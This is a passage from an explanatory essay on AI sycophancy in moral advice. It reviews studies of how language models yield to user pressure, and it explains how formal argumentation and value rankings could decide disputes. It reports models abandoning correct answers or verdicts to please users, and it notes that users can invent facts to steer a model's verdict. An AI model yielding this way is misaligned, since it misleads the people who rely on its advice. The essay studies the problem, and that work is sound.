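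The Bayesian measure compares each answer with 0.67. The model was off by 0.07 in the neutral condition and by 0.13 in the user condition, so the user's belief made it less consistent with its own probabilities. BASIL summarises these gaps over many questions as a root mean square error. Sycophancy can also reduce this error by accident. If the model had been too cautious about d in the neutral condition, giving 0.50, and had then given 0.65 in the user condition, the gap would have shrunk from 0.17 to 0.02.

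The same arithmetic applies to reply e. Suppose the model estimates that a user and friends like these would side with the wife in 60% of cases where telling is right and 50% of cases where it is wrong. Then e should raise the probability of *X* from 0.40 to 0.44. This should make the model slightly less sure of its verdict, but the change is far too small to reverse it.

Atwell and colleagues applied BASIL to six models, using short moral scenarios, questions about cultural norms, and questions about how conversations would end. A language model wrote the evidence for the moral scenarios. If Anna skips a friend's wedding because it is too far away, for example, the evidence might be that she supports three children and has no days off left. When asked for probabilities in the simplest way, every model moved towards the user's belief. The total shift ranged from 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5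 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama model. GPT-4o-mini moved by 0.40, but 0.32 of that appeared in the third-party condition, so pleasing the user does not explain most of its shift.

The user's belief usually increased a model's Bayesian error when the model was overestimating *X* and reduced it when the model was underestimating *X*. But the error was already large in the neutral condition, where the models' stated probabilities differed from the calculated ones by an average of about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The user's belief changed the overall error by less than 0.06 in every model. A measure this noisy can show tendencies across hundreds of questions, but a user couldn't rely on it to judge whether a particular revision was justified.

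The questions are also strange when the subject is morality. Whether Maya ought to tell has no influence on what her brother decides, so it is odd to ask how probable his refusal is if telling is right. The question makes sense only if it asks how often, among similar cases where telling is right, the person with the secret refuses to reveal it. A model may produce a number without estimating that frequency.

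BASIL can detect errors in how a model revises its position, but not in the position it started from, since a model can update correctly from a bad starting position. A user who objects to the starting position needs a different kind of test.

### When the source should matter

Comparing speakers doesn't depend on these probabilities, so it is the more useful half of BASIL for moral verdicts. Taken literally, though, it is too strict, because the user may know more than a stranger. The user may have spoken to Maya that morning. If Maya is the user, she knows exactly what she promised and how her brother is likely to react, so a model that gave her account no more weight than a stranger's guess would be ignoring its best evidence.

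Ma and colleagues found that models already discount users in this way. They gave models a reference note that supported the right answer, either on its own or presented as something the user thought. All four models made fewer corrections when the note was attributed to the user. Qwen3-8B, for example, corrected 53.7% of its errors after the plain note and 40.0% after the user's version. Some caution about users is sensible on encyclopedia facts, but applying it to d would mean doubting the only person in the conversation who knows what the brother said.

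The speaker's identity can legitimately affect whether the model should believe that the brother refused, but it should not affect what follows for Maya if he did. BASIL's neutral condition isolates the question of what follows by telling the model to suppose that d is true. Pulipaka and colleagues similarly allow that a source's reliability can matter but deny that seniority alone establishes anything.

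A user can invent a fact to get the preferred verdict. Shapira and colleagues found that most models shifted nearly as much when a user reported a lookup tool's result as when the tool itself returned it, so a user could get much the same effect by making up a result. A moral adviser can often handle this by giving a conditional verdict, such as "If he has refused, the case for telling her is much stronger." This answers the case as described without confirming that the description is true.

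### Training a model to resist

A developer with good criteria still has to get a model to meet them. The obvious method is to train the model not to yield, and Ma and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In their tests, a model gives a first answer and then receives either the reference note or pressure, in which the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. The yielding rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer under pressure, and the updating rate is how often it corrects a wrong one after receiving the note.

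Before training, the average yielding rate ranged from 17.1% for Qwen3-8B to 73.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. The updating rates varied less, from 53.7% to 64.1%. Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of replies, with one marked as better. In the anti-pressure training, the better reply kept a correct answer when the user pushed back.

The worst result came from Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER, a set of claims to check against evidence. Anti-pressure training cut the model's yielding rate by 32.9 percentage points, but its updating rate also fell, by 53.7 points for the reference note and 48.9 points for the user's version. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, the same model yielded 41.9 points less after training and updated about 10 points more. Anti-pressure training can therefore reduce updating along with yielding, but it does not always do so.

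Anti-pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but Ma and colleagues record a trade-off in nine of those 12. Some of these losses were slight, such as a fall of 1.2 points in one of the two updating rates. Training on both goals together removed the damage in the EX-FEVER case, where yielding still fell by 26.4 points and both updating rates rose a little, but it left trade-offs in seven of the 16 combinations.

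Ma and colleagues suggest that yielding to pressure and updating on evidence share mechanisms inside the model. Of the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding on one dataset, 32 to 45, depending on the model, were also among the 50 that contributed most to updating. The average changes in the model's internal activity after pressure and after evidence also pointed in similar directions. However, Ma and colleagues measured both changes against a condition with no second message, so some of the similarity may reflect only that the user had written again.

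The experiment used factual and mathematical tasks and models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the note always supported the right answer. It did not test any case like that of a user who offers a relevant consideration that a reasonable person might still judge to be outweighed.

### Stubbornness in larger models

Shapira and colleagues looked for the same pattern in much more capable models. They asked factual questions and added a claim about the answer, which they attributed either to the user or to a trustworthy source, such as an expert or a textbook. The claim was false for the half of the questions that the model had first answered correctly, and true for the half it had answered incorrectly.

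Neither Claude Opus 5 nor Claude Sonnet 5 showed much ability to tell good support from bad. Opus adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's answer 27% of the time. Sonnet's rates were 78% and 98%. Since half of the claims were true, Opus must have rejected many good corrections. It could have accepted at most 54% of them, and only if it accepted no false ones. Sonnet must have accepted nearly all the false claims. A test of sycophancy alone would make Opus look far better than Sonnet, because it would not measure how often Opus rejected good corrections.

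A difference between two models could reflect how confident each was in its first answers, so Shapira and colleagues also changed one model at a time, using system prompts against sycophancy and, in two open-weight models, direct adjustments to internal activity. The prompts mentioned only the user, but they reduced the influence of trustworthy sources as well as the user's. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open-weight ones.

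Shapira and colleagues told models that only a private grader would read the response, and the user's false belief influenced their answers about as much as before. If sycophancy served mainly to please the user, this influence should have weakened. The researchers conclude that factual sycophancy is a failure of a generally useful process, in which the model revises its answers using whatever information is in the conversation.

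Their most direct evidence comes from removing part of the model. For each weight, one of the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce sycophantic replies. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights to zero, excluding those that mattered most for ordinary answers. On new questions with familiar wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave way to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%. Its scores on reading, knowledge and coding tests hardly changed, and removing 1,000 similar weights at random had almost no effect on sycophancy.

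Shapira and colleagues chose those weights without using any examples of reliable sources, but removing the weights still made the model less responsive to such sources. When a reliable source pointed Llama to the right answer after a mistake, the shift in log-odds fell from 6.14 to 2.86. When the source pointed it to a wrong answer, the shift fell from 6.49 to 3.88. Removing the weights therefore weakened helpful corrections slightly more than harmful ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, both shifts also shrank, but the harmful ones shrank more.

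The operation had less effect on moral verdicts. On the Reddit dilemmas, it reduced the share of verdicts that Llama reversed under pressure from 33% to 28%, and Qwen's share from 54% to 52%. These models seem to give way on moral questions partly for other reasons. A developer therefore can't assume that the factual trade-off applies to Maya's case at the same strength, or that a fix for factual sycophancy will help her.

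### An explicit check on reasons

Pulipaka and colleagues found more encouraging results when they tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on everyday conversations instead of quiz questions. The models broke the rule about pressure in 33% of the sycophancy scenarios on average, and an instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced that to 5%. No model broke the rule about updating on evidence in any of the 16 runs, with or without the instruction. At least in these conversations, the models could resist pressure without becoming less open to evidence.

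None of the models ever broke this rule, though, so the results are a poor test of which one follows it best. Only about one scenario in seven targeted updating, and the evidence in those may have been too clear to ignore, as in the colleague's verified confession. Moral objections are rarely so decisive. The eight models may well be better at this than the small ones Ma and colleagues trained, but these scenarios are too easy to establish that.

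The instruction also made models more likely to ignore or misdescribe what the user had said about their own feelings and circumstances. The rate of these failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This matters in a dispute because a user who gets a cold rebuff after e may give up before mentioning d. A longer prompt that asked for warmth as well as firmness cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models that received it, with no increase in coldness. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

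Prompts of this kind are easy to use and worth using, but they are unreliable on moral questions. The firmer of Shapira and colleagues' two prompts cut Llama's moral reversals from 33% to 14% but raised Qwen's from 54% to 61%. A prompt also leaves the decision about what counts as a reason inside the model, where the user can't inspect it. Making the model more resistant in general is even worse, because a model that ignores both d and e is no more contestable than one that accepts both.

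Alternatively, the check could be a separate step with a visible result. Before changing the verdict, the system would have to record which claim the message adds, whether that claim is already on record, and which part of the existing case it counts against. For e, that last entry would be blank. If the system gets this wrong, perhaps by recording a real objection as mere insistence, the user can dispute the faulty entry.

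## How attack and defence settle which arguments stand

Once a system has recorded which claim a message adds and what that claim counts against, it needs rules for working out which arguments stand. Most later work in formal argumentation builds on the rules in Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. These rules depend only on which arguments attack which, not on how an argument is worded or who made it.

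Dung starts from the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best" and illustrates it with a quarrel between people from two countries at war. The first speaker says their governments can't negotiate because the second speaker's government doesn't recognise the first's. The second replies that the first speaker's government doesn't recognise the second's either, so neither can blame the other without taking equal blame. The first speaker adds that the second's government is a terrorist one, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the second speaker doesn't answer, the first wins.

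Maya's case has the same structure before the user replies. Arguments a and b attack each other, because Maya cannot both keep the secret and reveal it. Argument c attacks b, because the wife will not sign in ignorance if her husband tells her first. Nothing attacks c, so c stands for now.

### Computing the grounded extension

Formally, an argument graph is a set of arguments together with a set of ordered pairs, where the pair (*x*, *y*) means that *x* attacks *y*. Maya's graph starts with the arguments a, b and c and the pairs (a, b), (b, a) and (c, b). Dung then defines what it takes for a set of arguments *S* to hold together:

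- *S* is conflict-free if no argument in *S* attacks an argument in *S*.
- *S* defends an argument *x* if, for every argument that attacks *x*, something in *S* attacks that attacker.
- *S* is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

The set {a, c} is admissible. So is {a} on its own, since a attacks its only attacker. But {b} is not, because it contains nothing that attacks c.

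A graph usually has several admissible sets, and a semantics is a rule for selecting among them. The sets it selects are its extensions. Grounded semantics is the most cautious of Dung's rules and always gives exactly one extension. For a finite graph, the procedure is short:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Add every argument that the accepted arguments defend.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

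If *F*(*S*) stands for all the arguments that *S* defends, this amounts to applying *F* to the empty set, then to the result, and so on until the result stops changing. Before the user replies:

*F*(∅) = {c}
*F*({c}) = {a, c}
*F*({a, c}) = {a, c}

Only c enters in the first round. The second round adds a, because c attacks b, the only attacker of a. The grounded extension is therefore {a, c}, and the verdict is to keep the secret. Restoring an argument by attacking its attacker is called reinstatement, and here c reinstates a.

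Reply d, "He has now said he will not tell her", adds one argument and one pair, (d, c):

*F*(∅) = {d}
*F*({d}) = {d}

Now c is out, so a has lost its defender. Argument a still attacks b, but under this procedure an argument can't be accepted by defending itself. The extension contains only the brother's refusal, so the system no longer has a justification for "keep the secret" and still has none for "tell".

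Some researchers express the result as labels. *Constraints and changes*, a survey of how argument graphs change, describes three: an argument is "in" if the extension contains it, "out" if the extension attacks it, and "undecided" otherwise. Once d is added, argument c is out, but a and b are both undecided, so the system has not rejected the promise as a reason.

Reply e, "I feel you are wrong and my friends agree", adds no attack. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2010) treats an argument without links as a trivial case, since it joins every extension. If the system stores e as an argument, the grounded extension grows from {a, c} to {a, c, e}, but the verdict stays the same. Repeating d doesn't change the verdict either, because the second copy would attack an argument that is already out.

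### More than one defensible position

A preferred extension is an admissible set that no further argument can join without making it inadmissible. Before d is added, the only preferred extension is {a, c}. Afterwards there are two, {a, d} and {b, d}. Someone who holds a and d can answer b by citing the promise, while someone who holds b and d can answer a by citing the debt and c by citing the brother's refusal.

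The Nixon diamond is a standard example of this kind of standoff. Richard Nixon was a Republican, so presumably not a pacifist, but also a Quaker, so presumably a pacifist. Dung's graph for it has two preferred extensions and an empty grounded extension.

When there are several extensions, a system can accept an argument credulously, which requires at least one extension to contain it, or sceptically, which requires all of them to contain it. Once d is added, Maya's system would accept a, b and d credulously but only d sceptically.

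Under Dung's third, stricter rule, a stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. In Maya's case the stable extensions are the same as the preferred ones, but some graphs have no stable extensions. Baumann, Doutre and colleagues (2021) point out in *Enforcement in Formal Argumentation* that adding a self-attacking argument can eliminate every stable extension. Stable semantics is therefore a poor choice for an open conversation, because a user might disable every verdict with something like "No argument here can be trusted, including this one".

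Cayrol and colleagues note that all three rules give the same single extension when the graph contains no cycle, meaning no chain of attacks that leads back to where it began. The choice of rule therefore doesn't matter in a dispute where each objection attacks only the one before it. But two duties that attack each other form a cycle, so the choice can matter in any moral dilemma.

### Opening up the arguments

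Dung treats arguments as points with no inner parts, so the theory can't tell a system whether d really attacks c. ASPIC+, a framework that grew out of a European research project, fills this gap. As Modgil and Prakken, in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, explain, it builds arguments from premises and two kinds of rule. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion, while a defeasible rule only creates a presumption in its favour. "If you promised to do something, you should do it" is defeasible. An argument can then attack another in one of three ways:

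- Undermining targets a premise. Argument b assumes that the wife will sign without knowing, and c contradicts this.
- Rebutting targets the conclusion of a defeasible step. Arguments a and b rebut each other, since one concludes that Maya should keep the secret and the other that she should reveal it.
- Undercutting targets the step itself. If c rests on the brother's earlier assurance that he would tell his wife, d can leave that premise alone and deny that the assurance is still a guide to what he will do.

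Reply d could also count as a rebuttal, since he says he won't tell her and so presumably won't. But c concludes that he will, so c would then rebut d in return, which would change the result. A retrospective on Dung's paper, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (subtitled "25 years later"), works through graphs with exactly this shape, including a dispute over whether a clinical trial is reliable enough to justify changing a patient's drug. The grounded extension is empty in these graphs because every argument has an attacker. In Maya's case the preferred extensions would be {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, d}, so the claim that the brother will tell his wife would survive as one defensible view. The undercutting reading seems better because a withdrawn assurance is hardly evidence, but the system has to choose between the two readings before it can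 draw the graph.

Preferences can also break such ties. In ASPIC+, an undermining or rebutting attack succeeds, and so counts as a defeat, unless the part it targets is strictly stronger than the attacker. An undercutting attack always succeeds. If the brother's latest statement outranks his earlier one, d defeats c but c doesn't defeat d, which restores the one-way arrow. If the promise outranks the debt, b no longer defeats a, and the grounded extension once d is added becomes {a, d}. ASPIC+ doesn't specify the source of these preferences, which could be a ranking of moral values.

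Even when the preferences between individual rules are fixed, whole arguments can be compared in more than one way. Modgil and Prakken give the example of a professor who snores in a library. One rule says that snoring is misbehaviour, another that the library may refuse entry to people who misbehave, and a third that it may not refuse professors. Suppose the rule about refusing people who misbehave outranks the rule about professors, the rule about snoring is weaker than both, and the evidence of snoring is weaker than the evidence that the person is a professor. The library may then refuse the professor if we compare only the last rule in each argument, but not if we compare the arguments by their weakest parts.

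Modgil and Prakken report the view that the last-rule method suits legal and other normative reasoning, while the weakest-part method suits reasoning about facts. Moral arguments often combine normative and factual reasoning. Argument b depends on a factual guess, that the wife would refuse the loan if she knew, and on a principle about preventing harm. Only the principles count under the last-rule method, but under the weakest-part method, doubt about the wife's reaction weakens b, so the argument for keeping the promise could prevail.

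### Keeping the conclusions consistent

Structured arguments can also produce nonsense. Caminada and Amgoud (2005), in *An Axiomatic Account of Formal Argumentation*, found that many straightforward ways of applying Dung's theory give very unintuitive results, and they proposed postulates that any system should satisfy. The fuller treatment by Caminada and Amgoud, in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, leads to four requirements in ASPIC+:

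- An extension that contains an argument also contains the smaller arguments from which it is built.
- An extension contains everything that follows from its conclusions by strict rules.
- Its conclusions do not contradict each other.
- Nothing that follows from those conclusions by strict rules produces a contradiction.

Modgil and Prakken show how a small omission can lead an argumentation system to contradictory conclusions. In their example, a man wears a ring, so he is presumably married, but he is also a party animal, so he is presumably a bachelor. Under a strict rule, married people are not bachelors. If the party-animal presumption is the stronger one, the argument from the ring that he is not a bachelor is too weak to defeat the argument that he is. Nothing attacks the claim that he is married, because the system lacks the reverse rule, that bachelors are not married. Every argument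 therefore survives, and the system concludes that he both is and is not a bachelor.

With the reverse rule, "bachelor" defeats "married" and the contradiction disappears. A system advising Maya that lacked such a rule could tell her both to keep the secret and to reveal it. ASPIC+ satisfies all four postulates if its strict rules include such reversals, its unquestionable premises are consistent, and its preferences meet some modest conditions. Satisfying the postulates rules out incoherent advice, but a system that ranked every promise above every life could still satisfy them and give bad advice.

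### What one more argument can change

Cayrol and colleagues classify the effects of adding an argument. Under grounded semantics, d makes an "altering" change because there is still one extension, but it no longer includes every argument from the old one. They remark that an altering change forces a new look at the problem, so the model should re-examine the problem for the user after d is added. Under preferred semantics, d makes a "questioning" change because the number of extensions rises from one to two.

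They also prove that a new argument can remove another from the grounded extension only if a chain of attacks with an odd number of steps leads from the new argument to the other. The chain from d to c has one step, and the chain from d to a, through c and b, has three. Without a link, reply e starts no such chain, so it cannot remove any argument.

Further facts could still settle Maya's case. If her brother releases her from the promise, this attacks a, and b enters the grounded extension alongside d and the new argument. If the bank has already told the wife about the job loss, this attacks b, and a returns to the extension instead.

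Research on enforcement studies what someone would have to add to get a chosen argument accepted. Baumann and colleagues show that any conflict-free set of existing arguments can always be brought into an extension by adding a single new argument that attacks everything outside the set and that no existing argument attacks. In Maya's original graph, getting b into a preferred extension takes one new attack, on c, while getting it into the grounded extension takes two, on a and c.

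No new argument can make the system accept two arguments that attack each other, such as a and b. And a new argument that attacks none of the existing ones can't make the system accept an argument it has rejected.

Prakken (2023), in *Relating Abstract and Structured Accounts of Argumentation Dynamics*, objects that the enforcement theorem assumes the required argument is available and allowed. In ASPIC+, an argument built entirely from unquestionable premises and strict rules cannot be attacked, and the rules of a debate may exclude some kinds of evidence. But Prakken also says that people in natural-language debates can often say and challenge anything, and this is broadly true of a chat with a language model. A user who wants b accepted needs only to claim that the brother has refused to tell his wife and has released Maya from her promise. Claims therefore have to be checked before they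 enter the graph, because the computation treats an invented claim exactly like a fact.

### How much judgment remains

Once the graph is fixed, there is a fairly strong case for calling this principled updating, because the result follows from the recorded arguments and attacks and anyone can recompute it. But people or models have to choose the arguments, attacks and semantics, and each choice can decide the outcome.

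If the model had never recorded c, the graph would have contained only a and b attacking each other. The grounded extension would have been empty from the start, "keep the secret" would have had no justification, and d would have had nothing to attack. The apparent success of d depends on the system recording an assumption that it could easily have left unstated.

The outcome depends just as much on how the system treats e. The table shows what happens if it adds e to the original graph in different ways.

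| How the system records e | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to nothing | {a, c, e} | {a, c, e} |
| e attacks a | {c, e} | {c, e} |
| e and a attack each other | {c} | {a, c} and {c, e} |

A single mistaken attack from e is enough to remove a from the grounded extension, even if a attacks e in return. No such error gets b accepted, so the user can't obtain "tell" this way, but the original verdict loses its justification. Under preferred semantics, a verdict can remain one defensible option despite a mutual attack. A bare counterclaim therefore unsettles a verdict more easily under grounded semantics, the more cautious of the two, which is odd for a method meant to resist pressure.

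Once d is added, grounded semantics gives Maya no verdict. That accurately reflects a real conflict of duties, but a system that gave no verdict on every dilemma would be of little use as an adviser. Credulous acceptance under preferred semantics is more permissive, but it still responds to the new fact: it rejects b before d is added and makes it defensible afterwards. However, it then allows either verdict, so a sycophantic model could pick whichever one the user seems to want and cite a valid extension in support.

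Changing the semantics during a dispute would be worse. Baumann and colleagues compare this to changing the standard of proof, such as by moving from criminal to civil law. If the system switched from grounded semantics to credulous acceptance after d, "keep the secret" would become acceptable again without anyone offering a reason. A developer should set the rule in advance and tell users what it is.

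Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is a promising middle course. It can accept more arguments than grounded semantics, since the arguments common to all preferred extensions need not coincide with the grounded extension, as Dung notes. Suppose someone adds, after d, that Maya should urge her brother to tell his wife before the signing, and someone else objects that this is none of Maya's business. Both a and b attack the objection, because her brother involved her when he asked for the promise and his wife could be harmed. Grounded semantics has accepted neither a nor b, so it can't use either to defeat the objection, and the suggestion stays undecided. But both preferred extensions defeat the objection and contain the suggestion. Maya would get advice that stands whichever duty matters more, although the system still couldn't settle what she should do if her brother refuses again.

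## How a ranking of values decides a moral conflict

Once Maya's brother has refused to tell his wife, Dung's rules leave two defensible positions and give no reason to choose between them. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon proposed looking for that reason in the values behind the arguments. He gives the example of a quarrel over taxes in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003). One side wants to raise them to promote equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides agree that each policy would have its promised effect and that equality and enterprise are both good. They disagree only about which matters more, so further evidence about taxes won't settle the dispute.

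A value-based framework labels each argument in a graph with the value it promotes and adds a ranking of those values, called an audience. The term comes from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who stressed that speakers address their arguments to people with particular values. For a given audience, an argument *x* defeats an argument *y* if:

- *x* attacks *y*, and
- the audience does not rank the value of *y* above the value of *x*.

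An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. Otherwise it succeeds, including when both arguments promote the same value or the audience has not ranked the two values. A program deletes the failed attacks and applies Dung's rules to what remains.

Some arguments only state facts and promote no value. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank first. People may rank life and property in either order, but rejecting a fact because it conflicts with a cherished value is wishful thinking.

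### Maya's case under two rankings

Suppose a promotes fidelity, b promotes protection from harm, and c and d are matters of fact. Since fact always ranks first, only two rankings are possible. The table shows which arguments are accepted under each.

| State of the dispute | Fidelity above protection | Protection above fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Before d | {a, c}: keep the secret | {a, c}: keep the secret |
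| After d | {a, d}: keep the secret | {b, d}: tell |
| After d, if c and d attack each other | {a, c} or {a, d}: keep the secret either way | {a, c}: keep the secret, or {b, d}: tell |

Before argument d is introduced, even someone who puts protection first should advise Maya to keep the secret. Argument c states a fact, and a fact outranks any value, so c defeats b and a stands. Both audiences accept d, which defeats c and leaves the ranking to decide between the two duties. The attack from the lower-ranked duty fails, so a wins if fidelity ranks higher and b wins if protection does.

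Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, subjectively acceptable if only some do, and indefensible if none does. Reply d thus makes both a and b subjectively acceptable, whereas before it a was objectively acceptable and b was indefensible.

The last row covers a dispute over the facts, perhaps because the brother has told Maya one thing and his mother another. Which statement is true affects the verdict for someone who puts protection first, but not for someone who puts fidelity first. A system could use this kind of calculation to decide whether a factual question is worth asking.

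### Appeals about facts and appeals about values

A user could argue for "tell" by replying with d or by saying "promises matter less than debts". Reply d changes the graph, and everyone has to take account of it. The remark about promises only selects a column of the table, without adding an argument or an attack.

A system can find out what a dispute is about by keeping its ranking fixed, adding the user's factual claim and recalculating. If it ranks fidelity higher, its verdict will still be "keep the secret" after it adds d. It can then report that the new fact has been accepted and that the remaining disagreement is about how much a promise matters. This is more useful than repeating the verdict, because the user learns what is left to argue about.

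Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009) describe an approach with different standards of acceptance for factual and practical arguments. A factual argument must belong to every defensible position (sceptical acceptance), while a practical argument need only belong to at least one (credulous acceptance). A traveller who values comfort over speed can rationally take the train while another who values speed more takes the plane. But if they disagree about when the train leaves, they can't both be right.

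Bench-Capon's framework assumes that everyone considers each value in the graph worth promoting, so it does not cover every objection to a value. A user who thinks a promise like Maya's carries no weight has to attack argument a with another argument, because ranking fidelity lower would still treat it as a good.

The label "fact" can also decide whether an attack succeeds. If a model mistakenly records e as a factual argument that attacks a, e defeats a under every ranking. If the model instead labels e with a value such as social approval, the attack fails for anyone who ranks fidelity above approval. A system should check this label with particular care, because a moral claim such as "nobody is bound by a promise like that" can sound like a fact.

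### Verdicts that hold under every ranking

Two people can disagree about values and still have to accept the same verdict. Bench-Capon shows this with a case from legal theory. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin by accident and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, to save his life. The first argument is that Hal is justified because he needs to save a life. The second, against the first, is that he infringes Carla's property rights. The third, against the second, is that he does not infringe them if he compensates her. The fourth, against the third, is that no one should have to die for being too poor to pay.

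If values are ignored, the argument about poverty defeats the argument about compensation, so the objection about property stands and Hal was not justified. Once values are ranked, he was justified under either ranking. If life ranks above property, the objection about property can't defeat the argument for saving a life. If property ranks above life, the argument about poverty can't defeat the argument about compensation, which then defeats the objection. The two audiences disagree only about whether Hal owes Carla anything.

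A system can state such a verdict without asking anyone for a ranking, but these verdicts become rarer as the number of values grows. If every argument promotes a different value, any argument that has an attacker will lose under some ranking, because an audience can put the attacker's value first. Suppose the suggestion that Maya urge her brother to tell his wife promotes protection, the objection that this is none of Maya's business promotes privacy, and a and b both attack the objection, as before. Once d is added, the suggestion succeeds under four of the six possible rankings of fidelity, protection and privacy. Three of them put protection above privacy, so the objection fails. The fourth puts fidelity first, privacy second and protection third, so a defeats the objection. The suggestion fails under the two rankings that put privacy first. Anyone who wants to stop a system from giving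 firm advice could therefore try to introduce another value.

For a single ranking, the calculation is quick and gives exactly one extension if the ranking covers every value and no cycle of attacks stays within one value. Every cycle then includes an attack from a lower-ranked value on a higher-ranked one, and that attack fails, which breaks the cycle. The last row of Maya's table has two outcomes under each ranking because c and d, which are both facts, form a cycle within one value.

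Checking every ranking is harder. *k* values have *k*! rankings, so ten values have 3,628,800. *Audiences in argumentation frameworks* (Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne, 2007) shows that deciding whether at least one ranking accepts an argument is NP-complete, and that deciding whether every ranking does is coNP-complete. No known method solves all such problems efficiently. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) shows that the problems stay hard even when no value has more than two arguments. They become easy if the arguments also divide into two groups with no attacks inside either group. This may not matter much in practice, since Bench-Capon expects two values to be enough for many disputes.

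### Arguing about the ranking

So far the ranking has come from outside the debate, but people also give reasons for their priorities. Sanjay Modgil extended Dung's theory to include such reasons, most fully in *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* (2009). In these extended frameworks, an argument can attack another argument's attack.

Modgil and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, illustrate this with two people discussing the weather in London. One says it will be dry because the BBC forecasts sunshine, and the other says it will be wet because CNN forecasts rain. The first adds that the BBC is more trustworthy, which blocks the CNN forecast's attack on the BBC's without attacking the CNN forecast itself. The second replies that statistics show CNN is more accurate, and that statistics are a better basis for comparison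 than instinct. The preference for statistics over instinct stops "the BBC is more trustworthy" from attacking "CNN is more accurate", so the argument for rain wins.

In Maya's case, "protection matters more than fidelity" would block a's attack on b, and the opposite ranking would block b's attack on a. The two rankings also attack each other. If neither side adds an argument, the same two positions remain tied. A user who only asserts a preference therefore can't make "tell" the only accepted answer, but may still turn a firm "keep the secret" into a tie.

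The user can do better by giving a reason, such as that the wife would be liable for the debt and never agreed to the secrecy. That reason blocks the preference for fidelity from attacking the preference for protection, so b wins. Someone can then dispute the reason, and the argument can continue as long as anyone has something to add. An appeal about values can therefore have grounds, as an appeal about facts can.

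Modgil and Bench-Capon prove that a program can translate layered graphs of this kind into Dung's ordinary graphs. For each attack, the translation adds an argument meaning "*x* defeats *y*", which a statement of preference can attack directly. The acceptable arguments stay the same, so existing methods for Dung's graphs still work.

### Combining the norms of several stakeholders

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, try to reach a moral recommendation without any fixed ranking of values. Their system, named after Pinocchio's cricket, advises an autonomous device. It holds a separate set of norms for each stakeholder, such as the law, the manufacturer and the user. The stakeholders supply these norms beforehand because, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out, a device may need to decide in real time and can't wait for them to send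 their views. Jiminy looks for agreement in four stages:

1. It works out what each stakeholder's norms recommend separately.
2. If the recommendations conflict, it puts all the arguments into one graph.
3. If that fails, it pools the norms, so that one argument can combine norms from different stakeholders.
4. If the conflict remains, it applies its own rules about which stakeholder takes priority in the situation.

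The main example is a smart speaker in Norway whose recordings reveal a serious danger to society. At the first stage, the law's norms require the speaker to obey the law, the user's norms require it to protect privacy, and the manufacturer's norms direct it to collect data without permission. The second stage leaves two positions: protecting privacy, or collecting the data and reporting the danger.

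The third stage makes the conflict worse by adding a third position. Under the manufacturer's norms, being registered in Norway counts as doing business there, and under the law's norms, such businesses must follow European data protection rules. Together, these norms produce an argument that neither stakeholder had alone.

At the fourth stage, Jiminy's rules rank the law above the manufacturer because the speaker collects data, and above the user because there is a danger. Without a danger, the user would rank above the law. The speaker should therefore obey the law, follow the data protection rules and report the danger, even though this compromises the user's privacy. The duty to report came from the user's norms, where the duty to protect privacy had blocked it.

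Jiminy uses its priority rules only as a last resort, and it ranks stakeholders instead of values. It also has a safeguard that would be useful in a conversation with a user. A stakeholder can't use its disputed description of a situation to trigger a rule in its own favour. If the user's norms took priority in emergencies, for example, the user couldn't win just by calling the mortgage an emergency. However, Liao and colleagues take Jiminy's priority rules as given, and whoever writes those rules decides the hardest cases.

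### Who chooses the ranking

If users may choose the ranking, the system can still capitulate to them. A user who wants Maya to tell can declare that protection comes first, and the program will return b. The user has given no more reason than in e, but the answer now comes with a formal justification.

One remedy is a conditional verdict, such as "Maya should keep the secret if fidelity matters more here, and tell if protection does." The user can't change this answer by insisting, because it already covers both rankings. A new fact or argument can change it, as d did when it turned one answer into two. But a person who asked for advice may not want the decision handed back, and an autonomous agent can't act on a conditional answer. The framework also accepts any ranking of values, including one that puts a small sum of money above a life, so a conditional answer could make an outrageous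 ranking look respectable. A sycophantic model might also state both options and then dwell on the one the user prefers.

The system could instead hold the user to one ranking across cases. Suppose the user said last week that a journalist should keep a promise of anonymity to a source, even though breaking it would save someone from a bad investment. That verdict holds only if fidelity ranks above protection, while "tell" requires the reverse. The user has to give up one of the verdicts or explain why the cases differ. Such checks are practical. Bench-Capon and colleagues show that a program can quickly test whether any ranking supports a complete set of positions, although testing whether any ranking supports a single argument is hard.

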